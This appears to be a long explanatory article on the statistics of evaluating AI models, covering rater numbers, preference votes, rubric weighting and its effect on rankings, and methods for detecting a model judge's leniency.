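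The chatbot safety data allowed a direct comparison between drawing new raters for each conversation and keeping the same raters throughout, because all 123 raters had rated all 350 conversations. At 5,000 simulated ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 with new raters and 0.045 with the same raters. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equal.) For mean absolute error, the best number of ratings per conversation was 40 with new raters and 100 with the same raters. When the difference between the models was smaller, accuracy needed 25,000 ratings to detect it with new raters. With the same raters, even 50,000 ratings, the largest number tested, were not enough.

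The toxicity data had a more usual structure, with one small group of people rating a batch of 20 comments and another group rating the next batch. Keeping the batches together in the simulation raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Thousands of ratings may therefore provide much less evidence than they appear to, and readers can't tell how much less unless the study also reports how many people gave them. Few public datasets record who gave each rating, and Pandita and colleagues had to work with three.

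### Why preference votes take so many people

Seven professionals were enough for a fairly stable ranking of translation systems, but public preference tests use hundreds or thousands of people. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected about 120,000 comparisons from 1,915 native speakers of ten Indian languages. In each comparison, a listener heard two synthetic voices read the same sentence and said which was better, or that both were good or both bad. The researchers then ranked seven speech systems by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.

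To find out when the ranking settled, the team recomputed it with fewer raters and measured its Spearman correlation with the full ranking. The correlation reached 0.95 with about 100 raters for all seven systems and about 200 for a set of five. The shorter list needed more raters because the 0.95 threshold is stricter for a short list. Swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.96 among seven systems, which still passes, but to 0.90 among five, so the five systems must be in exactly the same order as in the full ranking. With 200 raters, the team also needed about 1,000 different sentences to rank five or seven systems, but only about 500 to rank three.

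The order of the systems settled before their scores did. With 100 raters, the 95% intervals were still 21 points wide on average. That is precise enough to identify the winner, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS, which led by 72 points, but not to separate second and third place, which were 5 points apart and remained statistically tied even with all 1,915 raters. The 100 raters were also spread over ten languages, and the systems in the middle of the table changed places from one language to another, so a reliable ranking for each language would need more raters.

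Part of the explanation is how little one vote reveals. Let δ be the amount by which a model's win rate exceeds 50%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of votes needed to detect it as

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

The constant is (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.25, where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, 1.28 from a 90% chance of detecting the difference, and 0.25 is the variance of a nearly even vote. A model that wins 56% of the time needs about 731 votes, and one that wins 55% needs over 1,000. The median margin among well-sampled pairs on Chatbot Arena was 0.32, which takes only 26 votes to detect. But 17.6% of those pairs had a margin of 0.10 or less, as did 41% of comparisons on a similar site for computer code, and models next to each other on a leaderboard are likely to be among these close pairs.

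Lee suggests using a fixed set of carefully chosen prompts when the budget is small, because prompt-to-prompt variance was 1.5 times lower on MT-Bench than on the Arena. The benefit is not obvious from the margins, since the median margin was slightly smaller on MT-Bench, at 0.29.

The formula counts votes and assumes they are independent. If one enthusiast cast all 731, they would show only what that enthusiast likes. Preference tests differ most from expert scoring in this respect. Translators working from a list of error types are trying to apply a shared definition, and training can bring their scores closer together. A listener who says which voice is better is reporting a taste, and there is no correct taste to train them toward. The evaluator wants to know how tastes are distributed in a population, so the votes have to come from enough different people in it.

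Raters' expertise also matters. Riley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which untrained crowd workers rated translations. It concluded that each translation needed at least 15 ratings for a score close to the true one.

### How many people is a model judge worth?

If people are expensive, an evaluator may want to know how many of them a model judge could replace. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, call this number the judge's rater equivalence. They measure how well the ratings of one randomly chosen person predict those of the other people, then do the same with the combined ratings of two people, three people, and so on. Larger panels predict better, and the judge's rater equivalence is the panel size that predicts as well as the judge does. A poor method of combining the panel's ratings makes the panel predict worse than it could, so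 it takes more people to match the judge, and the judge looks better than it is.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares model judges with human raters on where a chatbot might place advertisements. Thirty-six people each gave 310 ratings, scoring from 1 to 5 how well ten kinds of advertisement would fit at each of 31 points in a chatbot's answers. Several model judges did the same. For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between that person's ratings and the average of the other 35. The ratings from a judge built on GPT-5 correlated with the group average more strongly than those of 29 of the 36 people.

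The judge's rater equivalence was only about two, so this is a weaker reason to prefer it than it may seem. Almost any individual is a poor guide to what a group thinks, and averaging two people removes much of their idiosyncrasy. Adding more people kept improving the prediction substantially, while averaging several model judges improved it only a little. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because models are less independent of one another than people are.

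Rater equivalence also depends on how reliable each person's ratings are. The GPT-5 judge's correlation with the human average was 0.66. If two people do about as well, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a low reliability of roughly 0.28 for one participant. If that reliability had been 0.5, a single person would have correlated at about 0.71 with the average, and the same judge would have been worth less than one rater. A rater equivalence of two for advertisements therefore doesn't transfer to medical answers or translations. It also doesn't show that the judge would rank models fairly, since a judge's scores can track average opinion across items and still favour one model's style.

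### One rating per item, from many raters

Riley and colleagues advise collecting one rating per item, which means that one person rates each output, however many people take part in the study. This doesn't contradict the finding that one rater can't establish B's lead over A. None of their simulated studies used a single rater, because no translator in their data had rated every document. Even the most lopsided study needed at least two people for Chinese and three for German.

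Resnick and colleagues prove a related result for tests in which models try to match human labels. If opinions legitimately differ, comparing models with one randomly chosen person per item gives, on average, the right scores and the right order between two models. Comparing them with a majority vote may give the wrong scores and order. Suppose everyone considers four comments out of ten offensive, and 40% of people consider each of the other six offensive. A model that calls everything offensive agrees with a random person 64% of the time, and one that calls nothing offensive agrees 36% of the time. Against the majority vote of a large panel, the first model scores 40% and the second 60%. The proof requires a new random draw for each item from the population whose opinion matters, so it doesn't apply when one person rates every item, which is a single draw however many items there are.

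The invented models show how much each choice matters. Every design below uses 100 ratings per model, and each rater scores both A and B on the items they see.

| Raters | Items | Ratings per item | 95% margin on B's lead of 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | ±0.46 |
| 4 | 25 | 4 | ±0.41 |
| 4 | 50 | 2 | ±0.35 |
| 4 | 100 | 1 | ±0.32 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 | ±0.26 |

The first and last designs in the table both collect one rating per item, and they have the widest and narrowest margins. Some overlap is still worthwhile, because an evaluator can't measure how much raters disagree unless they rate some of the same items.

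The number of raters needed depends on how much their tastes differ and how close the models are. In the example, an evaluator would need 16 raters to establish a lead of 0.10, even with unlimited items. With the larger differences in taste that Sadab and Sakhawat's emoji study implies, the evaluator would need 54.

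## How do rubric weights change the order of models?

Adding raters makes each criterion's score more precise, but it doesn't determine how much each criterion should count. The rubric's designer chooses those weights, and two designers who weight the same scores differently can rank different models first.

### The weighted composite and its crossing point

A weighted composite multiplies a model's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds the results:

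total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ is the model's average score on the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. One model's lead over another is therefore a weighted average of its leads on the separate criteria.

In the running example, model A beats model B by 0.6 on accuracy and trails by 0.8 on both completeness and clarity. If accuracy has weight w and the other two criteria split the rest equally, then

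A − B = 0.6w − 0.8(1 − w) = 1.4w − 0.8

A leads only when w, the weight on accuracy, is above 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57. With weights of 60/20/20, A wins with 3.76, ahead of B with 3.72 and C with 3.40. With equal weights, B beats A by 3.80 to 3.47. A also falls behind C if the weight on accuracy is low enough.

| Weight on accuracy | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 0.27 | B, C, A |
| 0.27 to 0.57 | B, A, C |
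| Above 0.57 | A, B, C |

B ranks above C whatever the weights, because B scores 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0 on the three criteria and C scores 3.4 on each. Decision theorists say that B dominates C. Readers can check for dominance from the criterion scores alone.

The order of the totals changes at the crossing point, but neither model has a clear lead near it. A's lead at 60/20/20 is 0.04, well within the ±0.32 margin of error for four raters who split 100 items between them. If that margin stays about the same under other weights, B has a clear lead only when accuracy's weight is below 0.34, and A only when it is above 0.80. Between those values, the weights determine which model comes first on the leaderboard, but the scores don't show that either model is better.

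### Stated weights and effective weights

A criterion with a 10% weight may have no influence on the ranking. In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), seven AI models ran a simulated online clothes shop. A program calculated each model's total score, with a weight of 70% for business (growth in the shop's net assets), 20% for reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 10% for continuity (the share of working periods in which the model was active). All seven models scored a perfect 1.000 on continuity, so it added 0.1 to every total and did not affect the order.

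How much a criterion matters depends on what is being compared. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, had three students of Korean language and literature mark six school essays and 24 essays by four language models. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. Every rating of a model's essay got the full ten points for spelling and standard usage, so that criterion didn't affect how the models ranked against each other. But the school essays averaged 5.28 on it, which accounted for more than a quarter of the models' 18.35-point lead over the school essays.

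So a criterion's influence depends on how much the scores vary as well as on its weight. It also depends on how the criterion relates to the others. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, set out the standard formula:

Var(total) = Σ wⱼ² Var(xⱼ) + Σ wⱼwₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

The first sum runs over all the criteria and the second over all ordered pairs of different criteria. The covariance, Cov, is positive when models that do well on one criterion also tend to do well on the other, which spreads the totals further apart. If models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, the two criteria partly cancel out.

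Researchers in educational testing proposed a measure of this influence in the late 1960s, which they called the effective weight:

effective weight of criterion j = Cov(wⱼxⱼ, total) / Var(total)

Effective weights add up to 1, like stated ones. The table compares the two for the running example.

| Criterion | Stated weight | Effective weight | Stated weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
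| Accuracy | 33% | −8% | 60% | 97% |
| Completeness | 33% | 48% | 20% | −4% |
| Clarity | 33% | 60% | 20% | 8% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) With equal weights, accuracy has a slightly negative influence, since the most accurate model, A, has a below-average total. Completeness and clarity favour the same model, so together they determine the order. When accuracy gets 60% of the stated weight, it accounts for almost all the differences between the totals. This three-model example is only an illustration, but the calculation is the same for larger numbers of models.

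A negative share is hard to interpret, which is one reason Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, preferred to calculate the fraction by which the variance of the totals would fall, on average, if one criterion were held fixed. When a criterion has a straight-line relationship with the total, this fraction is the square of their correlation. This measure can't be negative, but its values for different criteria don't add up to 1. In the running example with equal weights, it is 0.02 for accuracy, 0.60 for completeness and 0.85 for clarity.

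Paruolo and colleagues illustrated the problem with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If scores for publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1, with no correlation between them, publications are 49 times as important as either of the others. The dean can fix this by standardising the scores, which means rescaling them so that all three vary equally. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each is then almost three times as important as publications (0.66 against 0.23), even though all three have the same weight.

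Paruolo and colleagues then examined six published indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables. The developers' stated relative weights hardly ever matched the criteria's relative importance. In most cases, no set of non-negative weights could have produced the stated importance, because the criteria were correlated.

The criteria in rubrics for AI outputs are probably correlated too. Capable models tend to do well on most criteria, and halo effects can add to the correlation.

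Beauducel and Kock correct the weights by standardising the criteria, then multiplying the intended weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix (the table of correlations between the criteria). For the dean's second problem, this gives publications 46% of the weight and the other two criteria 27% each, so all three correlate equally with the total. But the correction can give a criterion a negative weight. Suppose one criterion has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two others, which have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. To make all three equally important, the formula gives the first a weight of −20% and the others 60% each, so a model would lose points for doing better on the first criterion. The corrected weights also depend on which models are in the test, so adding a new model could reverse the order of two existing ones whose scores hadn't changed.

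Whether the weights need correcting depends on what the designer meant by them. The ratio of two weights sets the trade-off between their criteria, so at 60/20/20, one extra point of accuracy makes up for three points lost on clarity. If the designer intended that trade-off, the weights need no correction, and the effective weights only describe which criteria happened to separate these models. But a designer who divided 100 points by "importance" was probably thinking about each criterion's influence on the result. In that case, the stated weights will mislead readers unless the designer also publishes the effective ones.

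### Choosing weights to suit a candidate

Anyone who sees the scores before setting the weights can choose weights to suit a preferred winner. *Rank-optimal weighting* (Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz, 2016) does this systematically with a method of the same name, which it applies to the OECD Better Life Index. The index scores 36 countries on eleven aspects of life, such as income, health and safety, and lets visitors to its website choose their own weights.

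For each country c, a computer searches for the non-negative weights that maximise

the number of rivals k for which Σ wⱼ(xⱼ(c) − xⱼ(k)) ≥ 0

The first search looks for weights under which the country's total matches or beats as many rivals' totals as possible. Many sets of weights usually give the same best rank, so a second search picks the set that puts the country furthest ahead of the next country.

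With the right weights, 19 of the 36 countries could come first. A country with the best score on one aspect wins if that aspect gets all the weight, but with eleven aspects, at most eleven countries can win this way, barring ties. At least eight of the 19 therefore need weight on more than one aspect to come first.

Many countries did best when most of the weights were zero, which defeats the purpose of measuring several things. Lorenz and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum weight for every aspect. In the running example, A can come first if every criterion must have at least 20% of the weight, since that still allows 60% for accuracy. With a minimum of 22%, A couldn't come first, because accuracy could have no more than 56%. C can't do better than second under any weights.

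An honest evaluator can use the same calculation to publish the best and worst rank each model could get under any reasonable weights, which is more informative than a single ranking. If a developer announces the weights only after seeing the results, anyone with the criterion scores can check how many other weightings would have produced the same winner.

### What happens when researchers change the weights

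Changing the weights doesn't require any new ratings, only the scores for each criterion. Several studies have used this to test their own rankings.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues tried three weightings of the clothes-shop scores: the original 70/20/10, one that raised reliability to 40% by reducing the weight of business, and one that counted only business. The only change in the order was that GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash for fifth place when reliability counted for 40%. The criterion scores show that this result holds well beyond these three weightings.

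| | Business | Reliability | Total at 70/20/10 | Total at 50/40/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.748 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.720 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.689 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.655 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.619 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.471 |

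In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model that was better at business was also more reliable, so no weights can reverse those pairs. The exception is Gemini and GPT, which swap places when reliability's weight passes about 31%, if continuity's weight stays at 10%.

However, a headline finding of the study is less secure. Human experts who ran the same shop averaged 0.708, just ahead of DeepSeek's 0.700. They were more reliable than DeepSeek (0.944) but slightly worse at business (0.599), and Raghuvanshi and colleagues didn't include them in the reweighting. If reliability's weight fell from 20% to below about 13%, with business taking up the difference, DeepSeek would come out ahead. (The human average also includes some repeat attempts. Counting only the first completed attempt in each scenario gives 0.656.)

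In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to rebuild 1,000 scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. A model judge marked each slide out of 100, with 30 points for semantic structure (such as whether the arrows connect the right boxes), 25 for editability, 20 for text, 15 for layout and 10 for visual detail. The study tested four models, one of them in two coding tools, and ran each of these five combinations with two workflows, making ten set-ups. In the direct workflow, the agent wrote code with a general slide library. In the specialised workflow, it used a toolkit built for making slides and could inspect its drafts.

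The specialised workflow always improved the text and always made the slides less editable, so the better workflow could depend on editability's weight. The crossing point is easy to calculate. For GPT-5.5 running in Claude Code, the specialised workflow lost 2.88 of the 25 editability points, or 11.5%, and gained 0.67 of the other 75 points, or 0.9%. If editability is worth e points out of 100 and the other criteria keep their proportions, the overall effect is

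0.0089 × (100 − e) − 0.115 × e

The two workflows score the same when e, the weight on editability, is about 7.2 points, so the specialised workflow would have won only if the designers had almost removed editability from the rubric. For the same model in another tool, Codex, the specialised workflow was better unless editability was worth more than 45.8 points. For MiniMax-M3, the two workflows tied at 25.3 points, almost exactly the weight the designers had chosen, so the published scores give no reason to prefer either workflow.

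The overall ranking changed little across the twelve weightings that Fan and colleagues tried. Set-ups using GPT-5.5 always took the top four places, and the Spearman correlation with the published ranking never fell below 0.95. With ten set-ups, a correlation that high still allows four separate swaps between neighbours, so first place can change. When editability was worth 40 points, GPT-5.5 with the direct workflow in Claude Code took first place from the specialised workflow in Codex.

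The weights also affected how well the rubric agreed with people. When human raters compared slides in pairs, their ranking had a correlation of 0.975 with the judge's scores if editability was worth 5 or 10 points, but 0.900 if it was worth 40. The raters seem to have gone mainly by how the slides looked, although they received a summary of each slide's editable parts. People who have to edit the slides later may have different priorities, so this result doesn't prove that the original 25 points were too many.

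First place was much less secure in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, 2026), which tested whether eight models switch from reporting expert opinion to giving their own view when a prompt invites them to. The score combined the increase in sentences that take a stance (50%), the increase in phrases such as "I think" (20%), and how much the meaning of the response changes when the prompt is reworded (30%). Models that took consistent positions got a bonus. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.805, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.782 and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.781.

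The same four models stayed at the top and the same two at the bottom under every combined score Liu and Ren tried. With equal weights, Kendall's tau with the published ranking was 0.93, so one of the 28 pairs had swapped. But Gemma came first when they used the stance measure alone. Based on the published figures, Gemma overtakes DeepSeek when the weight on change in meaning falls below about 17%, if the other two parts of the score keep their proportions. Every combined score they tried gave change in meaning at least 20%, so the winner didn't change. They also consider this part flawed because it compares a different pair of prompts from the other two, and they sensibly decline to name a winner. Moving weight between the other two parts matters much less, since they rank the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.95).

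In the Korean essay study, the students stayed last under both alternative weightings that Park and Han tried. They could have ranked higher under other weights, because they had the highest average for creative content, 4.44 out of 10 against 1.39 for the models. If creative content had been worth about 44 of the 100 points instead of 10, the students would have matched the models' average. But the raters barely agreed about creativity. The reliability of one rater's scores was 0.19 for creative content, compared with 0.61 for the total, so giving it more weight would have made the totals noisier and changed what they measured.

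These cases suggest a simple test of whether a ranking depends on its weights. For any two models, let a be the first model's lead on the criterion in question and b its average lead on the others. The order reverses at a weight of

w* = b / (b − a)

If a and b have the same sign, there is no crossing point between 0 and 1. If they have opposite signs, the fragility of the ranking depends on how far w* is from the stated weight and whether reasonable people might choose a weight on the other side of it. Rankings are fragile when models have similar totals for different reasons, but not when one model is slightly better at everything. Most studies try a few alternative weights, which can easily miss a crossing point. Calculating the crossing point takes no more data.

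### How designers choose weights

The simplest way to set weights is to ask experts. Paruolo and colleagues describe a common version in which each expert divides 100 tokens among the criteria. For HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians also wrote the criteria, with a separate rubric for each conversation. They gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer shouldn't do. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

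Suppose a rubric awards 8 and 5 points for two good features and subtracts 7 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer with both good features and the dangerous dose gets 6/13, or 46%, while a safe answer with only the first feature gets 62%. Within one conversation, subtracting 7 points for a mistake ranks answers in the same order as awarding 7 points for avoiding it. The two methods can give different rankings when scores from many conversations are averaged. A 7-point penalty lowers the score by 54 percentage points when 13 positive points are available but by only 10 when 70 are, so the same mistake can count about five times as much in a short rubric as in a long one.

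Category budgets avoid some of this unevenness. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) uses 129 criteria to judge spreadsheets in the MBABench-2.0 benchmark, of which between 105 and 126 apply to any given task. It sorts the criteria into 12 categories and gives each category a budget, a share of the score that stays the same across tasks. If a category's budget is 10% and five equally important criteria apply, each is worth 2%. If only four apply, each is worth 2.5%. Extra formatting criteria in a task therefore don't give formatting more influence over the score. Within a category, a criterion's weight depends on its importance, which is rated on four levels from "ultra important" to "not absolutely crucial".

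Another method is to compare the criteria in pairs, because people often find it easier to say which of two things matters more than to divide up 100 points. The best-known version is the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. An expert says how many times more important one criterion is than another, and a calculation turns the answers into weights. If accuracy is three times as important as completeness and as clarity, and those two are equally important, the weights are 60/20/20, and model A wins the running example. If accuracy is only twice as important, the weights are 50/25/25, and B wins. The order reverses at a ratio of about 2.7, and few experts could say with confidence that accuracy is three times as important as clarity rather than two and a half times.

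Comparing pairs reveals when an expert's answers are inconsistent. Someone who considers accuracy three times as important as completeness, and completeness twice as important as clarity, should consider accuracy six times as important as clarity. But the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of items. The 12 categories in MBABench-2.0 would need 66 comparisons, and the 129 criteria would need 8,256.

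Whichever method a designer uses, a second group of people can check the result. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, compared rubrics written by human experts with votes from a panel on which criteria were essential. If n of N panellists call a criterion essential, it gets a score of

(n − N/2) / (N/2)

which runs from −1, if nobody does, to 1, if everyone does. They then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the size of the weights. It was negative for 10 of 48 rubrics, meaning that the criteria with more weight tended to be the ones that the panel considered less essential.

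The panel consisted of five expert personas played by GPT-5.5, so the study shows a disagreement between human experts and a language model, and the model may be wrong. Five votes allow only six possible scores, so many criteria tie, and a short rubric could get a negative correlation by chance. If the weights were unrelated to the panel's votes, around half the correlations would be negative. Ten of the 48 were negative, which suggests that most experts' weights roughly matched the panel's votes.

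Aich and colleagues also measured how much of its score a response can keep after failing one essential criterion. In a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria, it can keep 95%. Weighted totals in general have this problem, because enough small successes can make up for one serious failure. In MBABench-2.0, returning the original workbook unchanged would earn about 50%.

For that reason, Poeltl and colleagues report a pass rate as well as a weighted score. To pass, a spreadsheet must have the right final answers and fail no more than one ultra-important criterion, with separate limits for the three lower levels of importance. On one task, only one AI agent answered all 130 questions correctly. It still did not pass, because its spreadsheet failed two ultra-important criteria: its dates and ten-year horizon were difficult to change, and it stopped working after large changes to the inputs.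 The best agent passed only 16% of the tasks. A pass rule prevents good formatting from making up for a wrong answer, but the designers still have to decide which criteria are ultra-important and how many failures to allow.

### Are equal weights neutral?

Designers who don't want to defend a particular set of weights often make them all equal, but they still have to decide what should be equal.

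Park and Han found that the order of Llama 3.1 and Solar depended on whether they gave equal weight to each criterion or to each broad dimension. Llama 3.1 beat Solar by 73.37 to 72.43 when all 16 criteria had equal weight, but Solar won by 72.31 to 72.02 when the three dimensions of content, organisation and expression did. Organisation contained only two of the criteria, so weighting by dimension raised its share of the total from an eighth to a third.

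Splitting one criterion into several can also change the order of the models, even when all criteria have equal weight and the scores stay the same. Suppose the rubric in the running example replaces accuracy with three criteria, for correct facts, correct figures and correct citations, and each model gets its old accuracy score on all three. Each of the five criteria now has 20% of the weight, so accuracy has 60% in total and A wins. If the designer instead splits clarity into three criteria, A drops to last place, with 3.36 against C's 3.40.

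Even when everyone agrees on which criteria to use, weighting those criteria equally doesn't give them equal influence, as the dean found. Equal weights also imply that a point of clarity is worth exactly as much as a point of accuracy, and someone who wants an answer about a legal deadline may well disagree.

The better argument for equal weights is that they leave less room for manipulation. A designer who commits to the criteria and equal weights before seeing any results can't adjust the weights to help a favoured model. In practice, equal weights often give much the same ranking as more elaborate ones. In the study by Fan and colleagues, giving each of the five criteria 20 points produced a ranking that correlated at 0.98 with the original. But the rankings are only this similar when models that score well on one criterion tend to score well on the others, and in that case almost any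 sensible weights would give a similar ranking.

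## How is a model judge's leniency detected?

Weights can only combine scores that a rater has already given, and a model judge may score the same outputs higher or lower than people would. Calling a judge lenient or harsh requires a reference, usually a person or a panel, so every method for detecting leniency needs some scores from both the judge and the reference. The methods differ in what else they need and in how well they separate leniency from other things that affect a score.

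### The average difference on the same outputs

The simplest method is to subtract the human score from the judge's score for each output and average the differences. This gives the judge's offset, which is positive for a lenient judge. Both raters must score the same outputs, because otherwise a higher average from the judge might only reflect better outputs. When the outputs are the same, model quality and item difficulty affect both scores equally, so subtraction removes them and leaves the difference in severity, plus interactions and noise.

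Suppose a person and a model judge both score the three invented models' answers to four prompts. The table shows the judge's score minus the person's.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The offset is 5/12, or 0.42 points. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of 12, is 0.15. This gives a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.71, which suggests that the judge is lenient. But the calculation assumes that the twelve differences are independent, and they clearly aren't, because the judge was generous to every model on the first prompt and to none on the last two. Perhaps the judge missed a trap in the first prompt, in which case that prompt's three differences are really one piece of evidence.

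Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that allows for this kind of clustering. Miller's formula compares two models on the same questions, but the arithmetic also works for two raters on the same outputs. For each prompt, add up how far its differences lie from the overall average difference. Then

clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared prompt totals) / number of outputs

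The prompt totals here are 1.75, 0.75, −1.25 and −1.25, and their squares add up to 6.75. The standard error is therefore 2.60/12, or 0.22, and the interval becomes −0.01 to 0.84. It now includes zero, so these scores don't establish that the judge is lenient. (With only four prompts, even this interval is too narrow. The formula needs dozens.)

On three real question sets, Miller's clustered standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones. The largest ratio came from a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Another method is to draw whole prompts at random, with replacement, thousands of times and measure how much the offset varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method for paraphrases of the same question. It also cites a 2026 analysis by Messing, who found that standard errors in typical evaluations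 of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

### Why correlation cannot reveal leniency

Researchers often validate a model judge by reporting how well its scores correlate with human scores. The correlation between human scores x and judge scores y is

r = Σ(x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / √[Σ(x − mean of x)² × Σ(y − mean of y)²]

The formula uses only the distance of each score from that rater's own average, which is why the two raters who always differed by a point had a correlation of 1. Rank correlations don't detect a constant difference like this either. A judge with a correlation of 0.9 could therefore be lenient, harsh or neither.

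Measures of agreement, such as kappa, do react to an offset, but they don't separate it from other disagreement. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the two raters' scores, has the same problem until the analyst splits it in two:

mean squared error = offset² + variance of the differences

Two of the judges in Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian exam essays show why it is useful to separate a judge's average offset from the rest of its error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 243 points on the 1,000-point scale, and its scores were on average 189 points below the human ones. This offset accounts for about 60% of its squared error. Llama 3.3 70B had a typical error of 183 points and an average offset of 30, which accounts for only 3% of its squared error. The two judges' correlations with the human scores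 were similar, at 0.53 and 0.50, so correlation alone would not reveal this difference.

### Pass rates on yes-or-no criteria

For a yes-or-no criterion, the offset is the judge's pass rate minus the human pass rate. Outputs on which the two agree don't affect it:

difference in pass rates = (outputs only the judge passed − outputs only the person passed) / all outputs

If a model judge and a person grade the same 100 outputs, and the judge passes 12 that the person fails and fails 4 that the person passes, they agree on 84% of the outputs and the judge's pass rate is 8 points higher. If each had passed 8 that the other failed, they would still agree on 84%, but neither would be more lenient. The two pass rates are enough to calculate the difference, but an accurate 95% interval for it requires both verdicts on each output. In the first case, that interval runs from about 0 to 16 points if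 every output answers a different prompt.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and model judges marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. On average, people passed 69.8% of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo passed 68.6%, Llama 3 70B passed 72.4%, and the much smaller Mistral 7B passed 79.8%. Mistral was clearly lenient, yet its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking.

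Thakur and colleagues also tried to estimate what a judge does when it isn't tracking the truth. They assumed that a judge reaches the right verdict with probability Pc and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability P₊ whatever the answer. A wrong answer then passes only if the judge guesses and says "correct", which has a probability of (1 − Pc) × P₊. A right answer fails only if the judge guesses and says "incorrect", which has a probability of (1 − Pc) × (1 − P₊). These two error rates add up to 1 − Pc, so

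P₊ = share of wrong answers passed / (share of wrong answers passed + share of right answers failed)

They published P₊ for eleven judges, and it was above 0.5 for ten of them, including GPT-4 Turbo (0.69) and Llama 3 70B (0.90). They concluded that judges tend to say "correct" when in doubt. The judge in Zhu's study accepted 10.4% of missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present, which would give it a P₊ of 0.99.

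The estimate was an early attempt to give leniency a number, but it is easy to misread. Under its own assumptions,

judge's pass rate − human pass rate = (1 − Pc) × (P₊ − human pass rate)

A judge therefore passes more answers than people do only if its P₊ is higher than the human pass rate, not whenever it is above 0.5. GPT-4 Turbo's P₊ of 0.69 is almost the same as the human pass rate of 69.8%, and it passed slightly fewer answers than people did. The published estimates don't always fit the published pass rates. JudgeLM-7B's P₊ of 0.19 implies that it is very harsh, but it passed 74.5% of the answers.

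In a sample of one model's answers, GPT-4 Turbo correctly failed 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, so its errors weren't random guesses. It seems to have applied a looser standard to vague answers, and a difference in pass rates measures the effect of that standard without assuming that the judge guesses.

### Ordinal regression

Averaging score differences treats every step on a scale as the same size. *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, by Niu, Bradley and colleagues, gives the example of a scale running from "needs improvement" through "satisfactory" to "excellent", where the first step may mean much more to a rater than the second. Ordinal regression uses only the order of the scores and estimates the step sizes from the data.

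It assumes that a rater's impression of an output falls somewhere on a hidden continuous scale. Cutpoints divide that scale into the scores on the rubric, so an impression between the third and fourth cutpoints becomes a 4. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a version for testing model judges, which amounts to

log odds of a score above j = β₀ + β₁ × rater − cⱼ

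Here "rater" is +1 for the model judge and −1 for the person, cⱼ is the cutpoint above score j, and β₀ sets the average level. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The judge and the person are 2β₁ apart on the hidden scale. The odds ratio is e^(2β₁), which is above 1 for a lenient judge and below 1 for a harsh one. If a person would give an answer the top mark half the time, a judge with an odds ratio of 3 would give it 75% of the time. The basic model assumes the odds ratio is the same at every cutpoint.

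This method needs the individual scores, each labelled with the rater and the output scored. The analyst can then add terms for other influences, such as which model wrote the answer, and estimate the judge's leniency and the models' quality together.

The regression can also show whether raters disagree because of severity or noise. Dubois and colleagues simulated a group of human and model raters whose agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below zero. Agreement was much higher after they removed each rater's estimated severity, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness.

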